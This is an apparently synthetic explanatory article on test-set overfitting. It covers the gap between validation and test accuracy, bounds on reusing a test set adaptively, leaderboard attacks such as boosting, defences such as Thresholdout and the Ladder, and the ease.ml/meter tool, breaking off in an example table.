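# Tracking test-set overfitting through the gap between validation and test accuracy

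## What the gap between validation and test accuracy measures

A machine learning model overfits a dataset when it scores better on that data than it would on new data of the same kind. The familiar cause is training, because a model with enough parameters can memorise the examples it learned from. Test-set overfitting comes instead from how developers, who may be people or, lately, automated agents, build the model. They score a version, keep the changes that seemed to help, and score the next version on the same examples. After enough rounds, some of the changes they kept help only because of quirks in those examples. Despite the name, this can happen with any labelled data that developers score against repeatedly. One way to track it is to score every version on two sets, one that developers use freely and one that they leave alone, and watch the difference between the scores.

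### Three datasets and a development cycle

Teams usually split their labelled data into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the training set. Developers score against the validation set repeatedly, and may inspect its examples, while choosing what to try next. The test set is withheld from developers and used to estimate how a version will do on new data. Teams want to know the model's population accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole distribution from which the test examples came. They can't measure this directly, so they estimate it from accuracy on a finite set. The gap is validation accuracy minus test accuracy for the same version of a model.

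A development cycle is one round of changing a model, scoring it and deciding what to do next. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a typical cycle, in which the developer looks at the examples the current version gets wrong, sorts the errors into types and tries a fix, such as a new input feature, a different architecture or different hyperparameters (settings like the learning rate, which people choose before training starts). The *Datasets* page of Google's machine-learning course advises developers to use the test set only after the validation results look good, and warns that both sets "wear out" with repeated use.

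### Why repeated choice inflates a score

The validation accuracy of a model that nobody has tuned on the validation set differs from its population accuracy by chance, but these errors average out to zero. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) write any measured accuracy as the sum of the model's population accuracy and an accidental bias specific to that model and dataset. A developer who keeps the version with the highest score therefore tends to select for favorable accidental bias as well as real quality. As a result, the winner's score is too high on average, even if every score was calculated correctly. Selection optimism is the amount by which the best of many measured scores overstates the chosen model's population accuracy.

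For N equally good versions with independent errors, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the excess as σ × m(N), where σ is the standard error of one score and m(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(N) is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so the excess grows slowly with the number of versions. It also depends considerably on the size of the dataset, which sets σ. If the versions differ in quality, the excess shrinks to √(1 − λ) times σ × m(N), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality.

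The effect is large on small datasets. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculate that if 50 candidates are all 86% accurate and are scored on the same 200 examples, the best should score 91.2%. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) cites an older experiment by Cawley and Talbot, who tuned a classifier on 64 validation examples. Its error rate was about 4% on those examples and about 20% on test data.

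Selection can inflate a measured gain even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single candidate that replaces the current version only if it scores higher. If the change is actually harmful by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, it will fail about five times in six. When it passes, its measured gain overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the developer records an improvement of about half a standard deviation for a harmful change.

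These calculations cover only the choice among candidates. Developers usually also use the last score to design the next version, often after reading the answers the model got wrong. Scoring that new version on the same data is called adaptive reuse. Under adaptive reuse, the versions carry information about the dataset, and the inflation can grow faster than σ × m(N).

### Empirical and distributional overfitting

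What a team wants to know is how far the validation score flatters the model. Adding and subtracting test accuracy splits that quantity in two:

validation accuracy − population accuracy = (validation accuracy − test accuracy) + (test accuracy − population accuracy)

For any model and any data, the difference between validation accuracy and population accuracy is the sum of two parts, which Hubis and colleagues named for ease.ml/meter, a tool that reports on the gap after each new version. Empirical overfitting is the difference between a model's measured performance on the validation set and on the test set. When the measure is accuracy, this is the gap itself, and anyone with both scores can compute it. Distributional overfitting is the difference between the model's performance on the test set and on the population. Since the population accuracy is unknown, a team can only bound or estimate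 this part. If a model scores 90% on validation and 86% on test, and its population accuracy is 85%, the validation score is 5 percentage points too high. Of those, 4 are empirical overfitting, which the team can measure, and the other is distributional overfitting.

The name "distributional overfitting" can be confused with distribution shift, which is a difference between the populations from which two datasets were drawn. Distributional overfitting involves only one population and one sample from it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two under other names. Its "adaptivity gap", which corresponds to distributional overfitting, is the difference between accuracy on a test set and accuracy on the population it was drawn from. Its "distribution gap" is the difference in accuracy between the populations behind an old and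 a new test set.

A growing gap is good evidence of overfitting to the validation set only while the test set stays out of development. Hubis and colleagues model each new version as a function of the previous version, the training set, the validation set and any test-set feedback that reaches the developer. Without that feedback, the test set has no influence on any version, so it measures the fiftieth as fairly as the first. Once test scores influence development decisions, validation and test accuracy can both rise above population accuracy while the gap between them stays small.

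The gap can be close to zero even when a classifier has badly overfit both sets. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an extreme case in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated two sets of 10,000 examples, each example with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and were at least one standard deviation in size. She then took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the first set and let them vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, so the gap was close to zero while distributional overfitting was about 13 points. The paper calls these the training and holdout sets, but they correspond to a validation set and a test set that both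 guide development. Detecting the overfitting would require data that had played no part in choosing the attributes.

### What else opens a gap

A large gap is ambiguous too, because sampling noise alone can produce one if either set is small. Even a set with many examples can be effectively small if the examples aren't independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), which surveyed contests on the machine-learning competition platform Kaggle, found conspicuous differences between the two held-out scores in a contest where one of the sets had 90 examples. It also found them in a contest with about 4,000 examples, all of which were brain recordings from just seven people.

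The validation and test examples may also come from different populations. Hubis and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company on an anomaly detector whose validation data contained artificially injected anomalies, while the test data contained real ones from the company's history. Such a difference can affect accuracy far more than tuning does. In a scenario that Baygin and colleagues constructed with three medical centres, accuracy was 93% when examples from all three centres appeared in both training and assessment. Holding out one centre at a time gave 89%, 80% and 61%. A team that validated the first way and tested the second would see a gap of 4 to 32 points, even without overfitting through repeated selection.

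Contamination, the presence of test examples or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises test accuracy. This narrows the gap or turns it negative, and moves the error into the distributional part, where nobody can see it. Google describes a spam filter with 99% precision on both training and test data, whose developers had forgotten to remove duplicate emails before splitting the data. Copies of validation examples in the training data would widen the gap instead.

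Bugs can also create a gap. If developers rescale an input feature for training, they must rescale it identically everywhere else, and a scoring script that skips this step for the test set will lower only test accuracy. Subtler data leaks can create a gap too. In another constructed scenario, Baygin and colleagues normalised 240 examples with averages taken over all of them, including those held out for scoring, and got 88.3%. With averages taken from the training portion alone, the same classifier got 82.5%. Making that mistake only on the validation side would produce a gap of nearly 6 points without any overfitting by selection.

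The change in the gap since the first version is more informative than its size, because a mismatch between populations or a faulty script is normally there from the start, whereas tuning to the validation set begins only after the first version. If the gap was 4 points at the first version and is still 4 points at the thirtieth, the likely cause is the data or the code. If it grew from near zero to 4 points, overfitting to the validation set is the more likely cause. For a similar reason, Roelofs and colleagues singled out each team's first submission as the one least adapted to the data. Recht and colleagues note that a single model gives no clear way to separate adaptation from a difference in populations, while a series of models shows how the discrepancy develops.

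Subtracting the first gap is an imperfect correction. A harder test population may reduce a weak early version's accuracy more than a strong later one's, so the gap shrinks as the model improves and hides some of the overfitting. Recht and colleagues saw this pattern, with better models losing less accuracy on newly collected images. A sudden jump in the gap between two neighbouring versions is also more likely to come from a change in the pipeline than from gradual tuning.

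### How large a gap has to be: a worked example

Suppose a model is 85% accurate on both a validation set of 2,000 examples and a test set of 5,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty in these results. An accuracy p measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.80 points for the validation set and 0.50 for the test set. Because the two sets share no examples, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.95 points. At the usual 95% level, a gap is distinguishable from sampling noise only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, in either direction.

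A team that checks the gap after every version is more likely to see it cross that threshold at least once by chance. The formula also assumes that examples are independent, which they often aren't when several questions share a passage. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

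Suppose the team now produces 100 versions, all truly 85% accurate and with independent errors, and keeps the one with the best validation score. Selection optimism will inflate that score by 0.80 × 2.5, or about 2 points on average. If test scores played no part in the choice, the winner's test accuracy has no such bias, so the gap will also average about 2 points. That is barely above the threshold, and the gap still varies from one occasion to the next, so the team would notice the problem only about three times in five.

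Real versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces selection optimism. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Successive versions from one team are probably even more alike. When versions share most of their mistakes, chance raises or lowers their validation scores by similar amounts, so choosing the highest score adds less optimism. If, for each pair of the 100 versions, one was right and the other wrong on only 4% of examples, selection optimism would fall from 2 points to about 0.8.

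Similarity between versions also makes comparisons more precise. When two versions are scored on the same examples, the examples on which they agree cancel out of the difference between their scores, so only the disagreements contribute noise. For two equally accurate versions that disagree on a fraction d of n examples, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n). With 2,000 validation examples and d at 4%, that is 0.45 points, compared with 1.13 if the two scores were treated as independent. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general.

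The same cancellation applies to the change in the gap, which is one paired difference on the validation set minus another on the test set. With 4% disagreement on both sets, its standard error is about 0.53 points, so a change of a little over 1 point stands out from noise, compared with 1.9 points for a gap taken alone. In this example, the change is more precise than the gap as long as the later version disagrees with the first on fewer than 12.75% of examples, which is p(1 − p) for an accuracy of 85%. A thorough redesign might exceed that. To calculate the standard error of the change, a team has to store which examples each version got right, because the disagreement rate can't be worked out from the two overall percentages.

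### Which set plays which role

The name of a data split is a poor guide to how it is used. Kaggle divides its test data at random into a public and a private portion. Contestants submit predictions for all of it but see only their public score until the contest closes, so the public portion works as a validation set, although they cannot see its labels. On ImageNet, the official test labels are not public, and researchers report results on the split called "validation". Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, scores a model on that split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best-scoring state. When researchers tune and report on the same split, they cannot compute a gap until somebody collects a fresh test set, drawn as nearly as possible like the old one, whose scores have influenced none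 of the models being compared.

| Setting | Works as the validation set | Works as the test set | When developers see test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company project | Labelled examples that developers score after each change and may read | Labelled examples kept from developers | At occasional checks, ideally only at the end |
| Kaggle competition | Public portion of the test data, behind the public leaderboard | Private portion, behind the final ranking | After the contest closes |
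| ImageNet | Often no separate set; many researchers tune on the official "validation" split | The same "validation" split, 50,000 images | Throughout development |

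## Theory: how many evaluations a test set can support

A team can't measure distributional overfitting, but it can bound it. How tight the bound is depends on how many examples the test set has, how many models the team scores on it, and how much developers learn from each score. Most of the theory covers the worst case, in which developers use every score to overfit as much as they can.

### Models chosen in advance

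The team first picks an error tolerance ε, the largest error it will accept in a measured accuracy, and a failure probability δ, the chance that an error breaks that limit. Count each test example as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, so that test accuracy is the average of n such values. If the examples are independent draws from the population, and developers chose the model without any information about them, Hoeffding's inequality applies. This is a standard result on averages of bounded random values, and here it gives

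Pr(|test accuracy − population accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the test-set size for one evaluation:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is about 26,500 examples. Halving ε quadruples the number, while halving δ adds only about 3,500. The inequality holds at any accuracy, which makes it conservative. The normal approximation behind ordinary error bars gives only about 8,500 examples for a model with 85% accuracy.

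Now suppose the team has T models and finished all of them before scoring any. The chance that at least one measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the chances for the individual models, or 2T exp(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound, and it holds even if the models make related mistakes. The required size becomes

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For the same ε and δ, Hubis and colleagues estimate that evaluating ten models requires about 38,000 test examples. Evaluating 1,000 models requires only about 61,000, because the required number grows with the logarithm of T.

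This formula no longer applies once developers see test scores while still developing models. The simplest safe response is to collect a new test set for every model. Each set's failure probability must then be at most δ/T, so each set needs 38,000 examples, and ten models need 380,000.

### How adaptive reuse breaks the bound

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model does not depend on the test examples, which is true of the first model. If the developer lets that model's test score influence the second model, the second model depends on the test examples, and the inequality doesn't apply to it. The union bound is still valid, but it adds up a probability for each model, and those probabilities are no longer all known.

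Even one adaptive step can inflate test accuracy substantially. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a "boosting attack" on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits k random sets of yes-or-no labels for the n test examples, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. The kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance on average, and the vote combines these slight advantages. Its population accuracy is still 50%, but its test accuracy is higher by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

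On 4,000 examples, a normal approximation predicts that 400 random guesses would produce a vote scoring about 57%, while the best single guess would score only about 52%. With 1,600 guesses, the vote would score about 64%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public score. The leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, which was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

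### Counting feedback histories

We can repair the bound by counting every model the developer might have submitted. Suppose she learns one bit after each round, such as whether the new model beat a fixed target, and follows a fixed rule, so the same answers always lead to the same next model. Then there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. Somebody who knew her rule could list all 1,023 before drawing any test examples. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of them, and a union bound over the whole list covers whichever ten she submits. If she makes some choices at random, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices.

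With m possible answers per round, the list has (m^T − 1)/(m − 1) models. The logarithm of that number is roughly T ln m, so the required size now grows in proportion to T instead of its logarithm. It also depends heavily on how detailed the feedback is. For ten rounds, with ε and δ at 0.01, the formula gives:

| What developers see after each round | Models to count | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
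| Nothing until the end | 10 | 38,000 |
| One bit | 1,023 | 61,000 |
| Test accuracy to the nearest whole percentage point | about 10^18 | 234,000 |
| Exact test accuracy | about 10^52 | 627,000 |
| Anything, with a new test set every round | 10 | 380,000 in total |

If developers see exact accuracies, this guarantee requires more data than collecting a new test set each time. Rounding the scores, or replacing them with a few broad signals, makes reuse worthwhile. Hubis and colleagues based their tool's guarantees on this kind of count.

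Dwork and colleagues proved a general version in their 2015 paper on holdout reuse. If a bad outcome has probability at most β for every fixed model, and the feedback so far could have taken N different forms, then the outcome has probability at most N × β for the model the developer builds from that feedback. The result holds for any data distribution.

There are also far fewer possible histories if one answer is rare. At the same tolerance, a thousand rounds of one-bit feedback would need about 3.5 million examples, but about 250,000 are enough if "yes" can come up at most seven times. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden data and stops after a set number of yeses. A team could use it to ask whether each new model has overfit, and the number of examples needed would depend mainly on how many yeses are allowed.

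### The reusable holdout

Adding noise to the answers can let a test set support more evaluations. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many statistical queries can be answered accurately from n examples when each query may depend on earlier answers. A statistical query asks for a population average, such as the accuracy of a given classifier. Simply reporting sample averages can fail after a number of queries proportional to n, as the boosting attack shows. For a fixed error tolerance, a computationally efficient procedure that adds noise can answer on the order of n² queries, and a procedure with unlimited computing time can answer a number exponential in n.

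The noise has to provide differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer then learns very little about individual examples, which limits how closely she can fit their quirks. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the bounds on sample size and extended them to a much larger family of statistics.

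The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues applies the same idea to an open validation set and a hidden test set. Their procedure, Thresholdout, is based on the gap between them:

1. The developer submits a model, and Thresholdout computes its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, to which the procedure adds a little random noise, it returns the validation accuracy. The developer learns only that the gap is small.
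3. Otherwise it returns the test accuracy plus noise, and deducts one from an overfitting budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Most of Thresholdout's answers reveal almost nothing about the test set, so it can check exponentially many models as long as the number that overfit stays below the order of n², where n is the number of test examples.

Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on the simulated analyst who had reached 63% on coin-flip labels by choosing attributes on both sets. With a threshold of 4 percentage points, the analyst no longer overfit the hidden set, and the accuracies Thresholdout reported were within about 4 points of the true ones. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes carried real information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

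Thresholdout has two practical drawbacks. It hides gaps smaller than its threshold, and its proven guarantee requires enormous test sets. By the constants in the proof, checking 1,000 models to within 1 point, with 99% confidence and a budget of ten overfit models, would take about two billion examples. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and the simulations used 10,000 examples, with less noise than the proof requires.

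### Limits on any procedure

Efficient procedures can't do much better than this in the worst case. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient procedure can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen queries. They assumed, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n², which essentially matches the number that adding noise makes possible.

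Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but doesn't know which n examples the procedure holds. She builds her queries from a fingerprinting code, a scheme that publishers can use to trace a pirated copy back to the buyer who leaked it. Any procedure that answers these queries accurately reveals one of its examples. The analyst then excludes that example from later queries and repeats the process. Once she knows nearly the whole sample, she can easily find a query on which the sample doesn't represent the population. Hardt and Ullman's analyst spends about n² queries on each example, and so about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman found an interactive code that reveals the sample with only about n² queries in total. In both proofs the analyst encrypts parts of her queries so that the procedure can't learn about the population from them.

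The limits apply only if each example has enough attributes that the sample can't cover most of the possible examples. If the number of attributes is on the order of n², the n² limit holds even for procedures with unlimited computing power.

With 10,000 test examples, n² is 100 million. The constants could make the limit considerably lower, but a team that plans to score 50 versions is very unlikely to reach it. Raw scores are a more realistic danger to such a team, because the boosting attack works with far fewer submissions.

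### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt got around the hardness results by asking for less. A leaderboard doesn't have to estimate the accuracy of every submission, only that of the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, takes a step size η and publishes a new score only when it is a clear improvement:

1. Compute the new submission's accuracy on the hidden examples.
2. If it beats the last published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. The first submission always counts as an improvement.
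3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

The proof counts histories. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the published score can rise by η at most about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. To write down the whole history, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the value it reached each time. After t submissions, the chance that the published score is off by more than ε + η from the true accuracy of the best submission is at most

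exp(−2nε² + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

With a suitable η, the Ladder's error over k submissions is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When a leaderboard publishes every score, the boosting attack can make the error grow like √(k/n), so the Ladder's dependence on k is exponentially better. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can achieve an error below the order of √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

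The guarantee is loose at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 submissions, with ε and η both at 5 points and δ at 0.01, it requires about 51,000 examples and still allows a total error of 10 points. The Ladder did much better in simulation, where Blum and Hardt attacked it with a version of the boosting attack that votes only among the guesses that raised the published score. On 4,000 examples, the resulting bias was no larger than the bias from picking the best of k random guesses.

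The version Blum and Hardt tested sets its step size automatically. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. This threshold corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15, but they call the test a heuristic because adaptive submissions violate its assumptions.

On small samples, an attacker who can make unlimited submissions can defeat the Ladder. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 examples with 1,000 features, all unrelated to the quantity being predicted. They split the examples into three roughly equal parts, leaving about 40 for the public leaderboard. The attacker submitted a one-feature model for each feature and noted which one caused the last jump in the published score. She then kept that feature,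 tried adding each of the others to it, and repeated the process. After ten passes, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model had a public error of about 0.4, although its expected error on new data was about 1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees almost nothing for 40 examples and applies only to bounded measures of error. The squared error in this simulation is unbounded. Requiring larger improvements reduced the overfitting in further tests on data from Alzheimer's patients and other volunteers. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also propose a variant called LadderBoot, which publishes an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the score itself, making it harder for an attacker to tell which feature helped.

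### Benchmarks with many criteria

The Ladder's guarantee requires a single ranking. Many current benchmarks report several scores per model, such as one per task, and their users weigh these differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked how large a test set must be to track the best score under any weighting of d criteria over k adaptive submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once d reaches about log k, the required size rises to the order of √k, the same as for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. These rates hold for a fixed error tolerance and failure probability.

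The reason is that many more submissions can count as improvements. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria, where lower losses are better. Three models are submitted in turn, with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model beats the first because its average loss is 0.4 rather than 0.5. If only the second criterion matters, the third model is best, with a loss of 0.1. So each new model is the best under some weighting, although none is better than another on both criteria.

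Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible sequence of such improvements, each by at least a given margin, the frontier capacity. With one criterion and a margin of γ, it is about 1/γ, which is why the Ladder works. With d criteria and freely chosen weights, it grows exponentially in d, so about log k criteria are enough for each of k submissions to set a record under some choice of weights. Each record reveals information about the hidden data, and an attacker can use the leaderboard to answer k adaptive queries. The √k scaling remains even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately best. It largely disappears if users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, because reaching it would then require on the order of k criteria.

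They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using archived results for each question. In each trial they divided the questions into a calibration part, a reused part and a held-out part, and used the calibration part to pick two models that tended to fail on different questions. They then adapted the boosting attack to choose between these models instead of between labels. The attack submitted thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to decide which model answered each question. It kept the rules that appeared to do well, and the final router sent each question to the model that most of these rules chose.

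The attacker saw one of two kinds of restricted feedback. With scalar feedback, it saw a router's average score only when that average set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi counted a "false winner" whenever the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The score gap below is the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score during a run. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials.

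| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

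The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions, so every first place on the reused questions was false. Requiring improvements to meet a minimum margin reduced false winners, but less under Pareto feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with scalar feedback and 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins can also hide genuine progress.

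The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, and nearly all were random routers that no developer would seriously build. Allouah and Duchi therefore present the results as evidence of a vulnerability and leave open how often it affects ordinary development. I read the results mainly as a reason not to assume that good experience with single-score leaderboards carries over to benchmarks with many scores.

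### Why ordinary reuse does less damage

Studies of Kaggle and ImageNet have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation: developers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. The results on many criteria weaken that explanation for benchmarks with several scores. Researchers have proposed four other explanations, each of which makes a different assumption about the models, the task or the developers.

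Comparing models takes fewer examples if they make mostly the same mistakes, which Mania and colleagues found on ImageNet and assume in their analysis. Suppose a team wants to estimate the accuracy differences between ten models and a baseline, all to within 1 percentage point with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 152,000 examples, because it uses only the range of the difference on each example, which is −1 to 1. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and requires about 6,600 examples if each model disagrees with the baseline on at most 4% of them. Under adaptive reuse, the same reduction requires every model the developer might have built to disagree with the baseline on similarly few examples.

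Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*, proved that with m possible labels, the worst-case bias falls from √(k/n) to the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to logarithmic factors. A random guess is right only once in m tries, so an attacker learns less about the hidden labels from its score. For k = 1,000 submissions on ImageNet, with n = 50,000 images and m = 1,000 classes, the bias drops from about 14 points to 2, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the attacker starts with no information about the labels. A good classifier usually narrows each image to a few plausible labels, so the protection is probably smaller in practice.

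Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, instead assume limits on the developer. A worst-case developer remembers every answer and combines them optimally, as in the boosting attack's majority vote. Zrnic and Hardt model developers with a recency bias, who make little use of old answers, and developers with an anchoring bias, who give early answers the most weight. Their bounds range from the non-adaptive case to the fully adaptive one, depending on how strong the bias is. These assumptions seem reasonable for people working from memory, but they are less obviously true of an automated system that stores and can search every score.

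Arora and Zhang (2021) focus on how short a description of the final model can be. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the final model can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimizer and a training schedule. If a competent colleague who had never seen the scores could rebuild the model from a short description, then only a limited number of models could have resulted, and the union bound has to cover only those. The colleague's background knowledge must not come from the test set either. Someone who already knows which designs do well on ImageNet could rebuild a model from a very short description, but that knowledge would hide part of the model's dependence on the ImageNet test images.

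Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, turned this idea into a bound for AI research agents. They also tested the agents with prompts of a few dozen tokens and with one-bit feedback. For a description of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the error is at most √(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, 50,000 examples and δ at 0.01, that is about 6 percentage points. The bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including those that make no sense as instructions for training a model.

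## A tool that reports the gap after each version: ease.ml/meter

One way to apply the counting argument to a project is to decide in advance how many versions the test set must support and restrict what developers learn from each one. Hubis and colleagues built ease.ml/meter to do this. After each version, it shows developers the approximate size of the gap but not the test score. The tool grew out of projects with scientists and companies, whose developers often asked how large their validation and test sets needed to be.

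### How a session works

The tool separates two groups of people. Developers build the models and can read the whole validation set. Labelers supply the labels and can read both sets. The tool encrypts the test set so that only labelers can open it, and its guarantee assumes that they tell developers nothing about it. A session has six steps:

1. The developer chooses T, the number of versions she plans to submit, along with the error tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. She also submits the validation set and a performance measure, such as accuracy.
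2. The tool calculates how many test examples this requires, and labelers provide them.
3. The developer submits a new version. The tool scores it on both sets and computes the size of the gap.
4. The tool returns one of m signals, each of which stands for a range of gap sizes.
5. The developer decides whether the gap is too large. If it is, she can collect a new validation set. Otherwise she goes on to the next version.
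6. After T versions the tool stops and asks labelers for a new test set. Developers may then use the old one as validation data.

In an example from Hubis and colleagues, the meter has four signals, and the first covers gaps of 0 to 5 percentage points. Each signal also has a limit on distributional overfitting, which is 1 point for the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limits hold for every version in the session.

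### What a signal reveals

Developers can compute validation accuracy themselves, so an exact gap would reveal the exact test accuracy. With 100,000 test examples, that accuracy has 100,001 possible values, while a five-signal meter has only five possible outputs. If a developer's model scores 90% on validation and she sees the signal for 0 to 5 points, she learns only that its test accuracy is between 85% and 95%. She can't tell which score is higher, because the tool ignores the sign of the gap.

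A developer could find out more by deliberately lowering validation accuracy and seeing when the signal changes. She could do this by adding a lookup table that gives wrong answers to some validation examples, which wouldn't affect test accuracy. But each attempt would use up one of her T versions and return one of the same m signals, so the guarantee already covers this strategy.

The signal also gives a range for total overfitting, the difference between validation accuracy and population accuracy. If the signal covers gaps from a to b, and test accuracy is within ε of population accuracy, then total overfitting is between a − ε and b + ε. With gaps of 5 to 10 points and an ε of 1 point, total overfitting is between 4 and 11 points.

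Hubis and colleagues considered bounding total overfitting directly, without a test set. They rejected this because developers may score on the validation set many times, especially when tuning hyperparameters, and a bound that covered every use would require an enormous validation set. The bound would also fail if the validation examples came from a different population. With the split, the bound has to cover only the T signals, and the guarantee holds for a validation set of any size. They suggest starting with a moderately sized set and replacing or enlarging it when the gap exceeds the team's tolerance.

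The meter's signals are still less useful when the validation set is small. At 85% accuracy, a score on 200 validation examples has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the meter would often show a sizeable gap even without overfitting.

### The regular meter

Hubis and colleagues call the basic version the regular meter. The required test-set size again depends on how many models the developer might submit. Because the model she starts from also receives a signal, there are m possible first versions, m² possible second versions and so on, for a total of

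m + m² + … + m^T = m(m^T − 1)/(m − 1)

With this count in place of T, the formula for models chosen in advance becomes

n > ln(2 × count/δ) / (2ε²)

With five signals and ten versions, the count is about 12.2 million. For ε and δ both at 0.01, the meter needs about 108,000 test examples, compared with a total of 380,000 if each version gets a new test set. Without the signal for the starting model, about 100,000 examples would be enough.

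Each additional version multiplies the number of possible models by about m, which raises the number of examples required by ln m/(2ε²), or about 8,000 here. More detailed signals also require more examples. With ten signals instead of five, the regular meter needs about 142,000 examples for ten versions.

### The incremental meter

A team may care only about the worst gap so far, since its tolerance usually depends on the application and not on any one version. The incremental meter shows the highest signal that any version has received, so its reading can stay the same or rise, but never fall. The following invented example uses ranges of 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–10 and over 10 points:

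| Version | Gap, hidden from developers | Regular meter | Incremental meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 points | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.3 points | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 2 | 3 |

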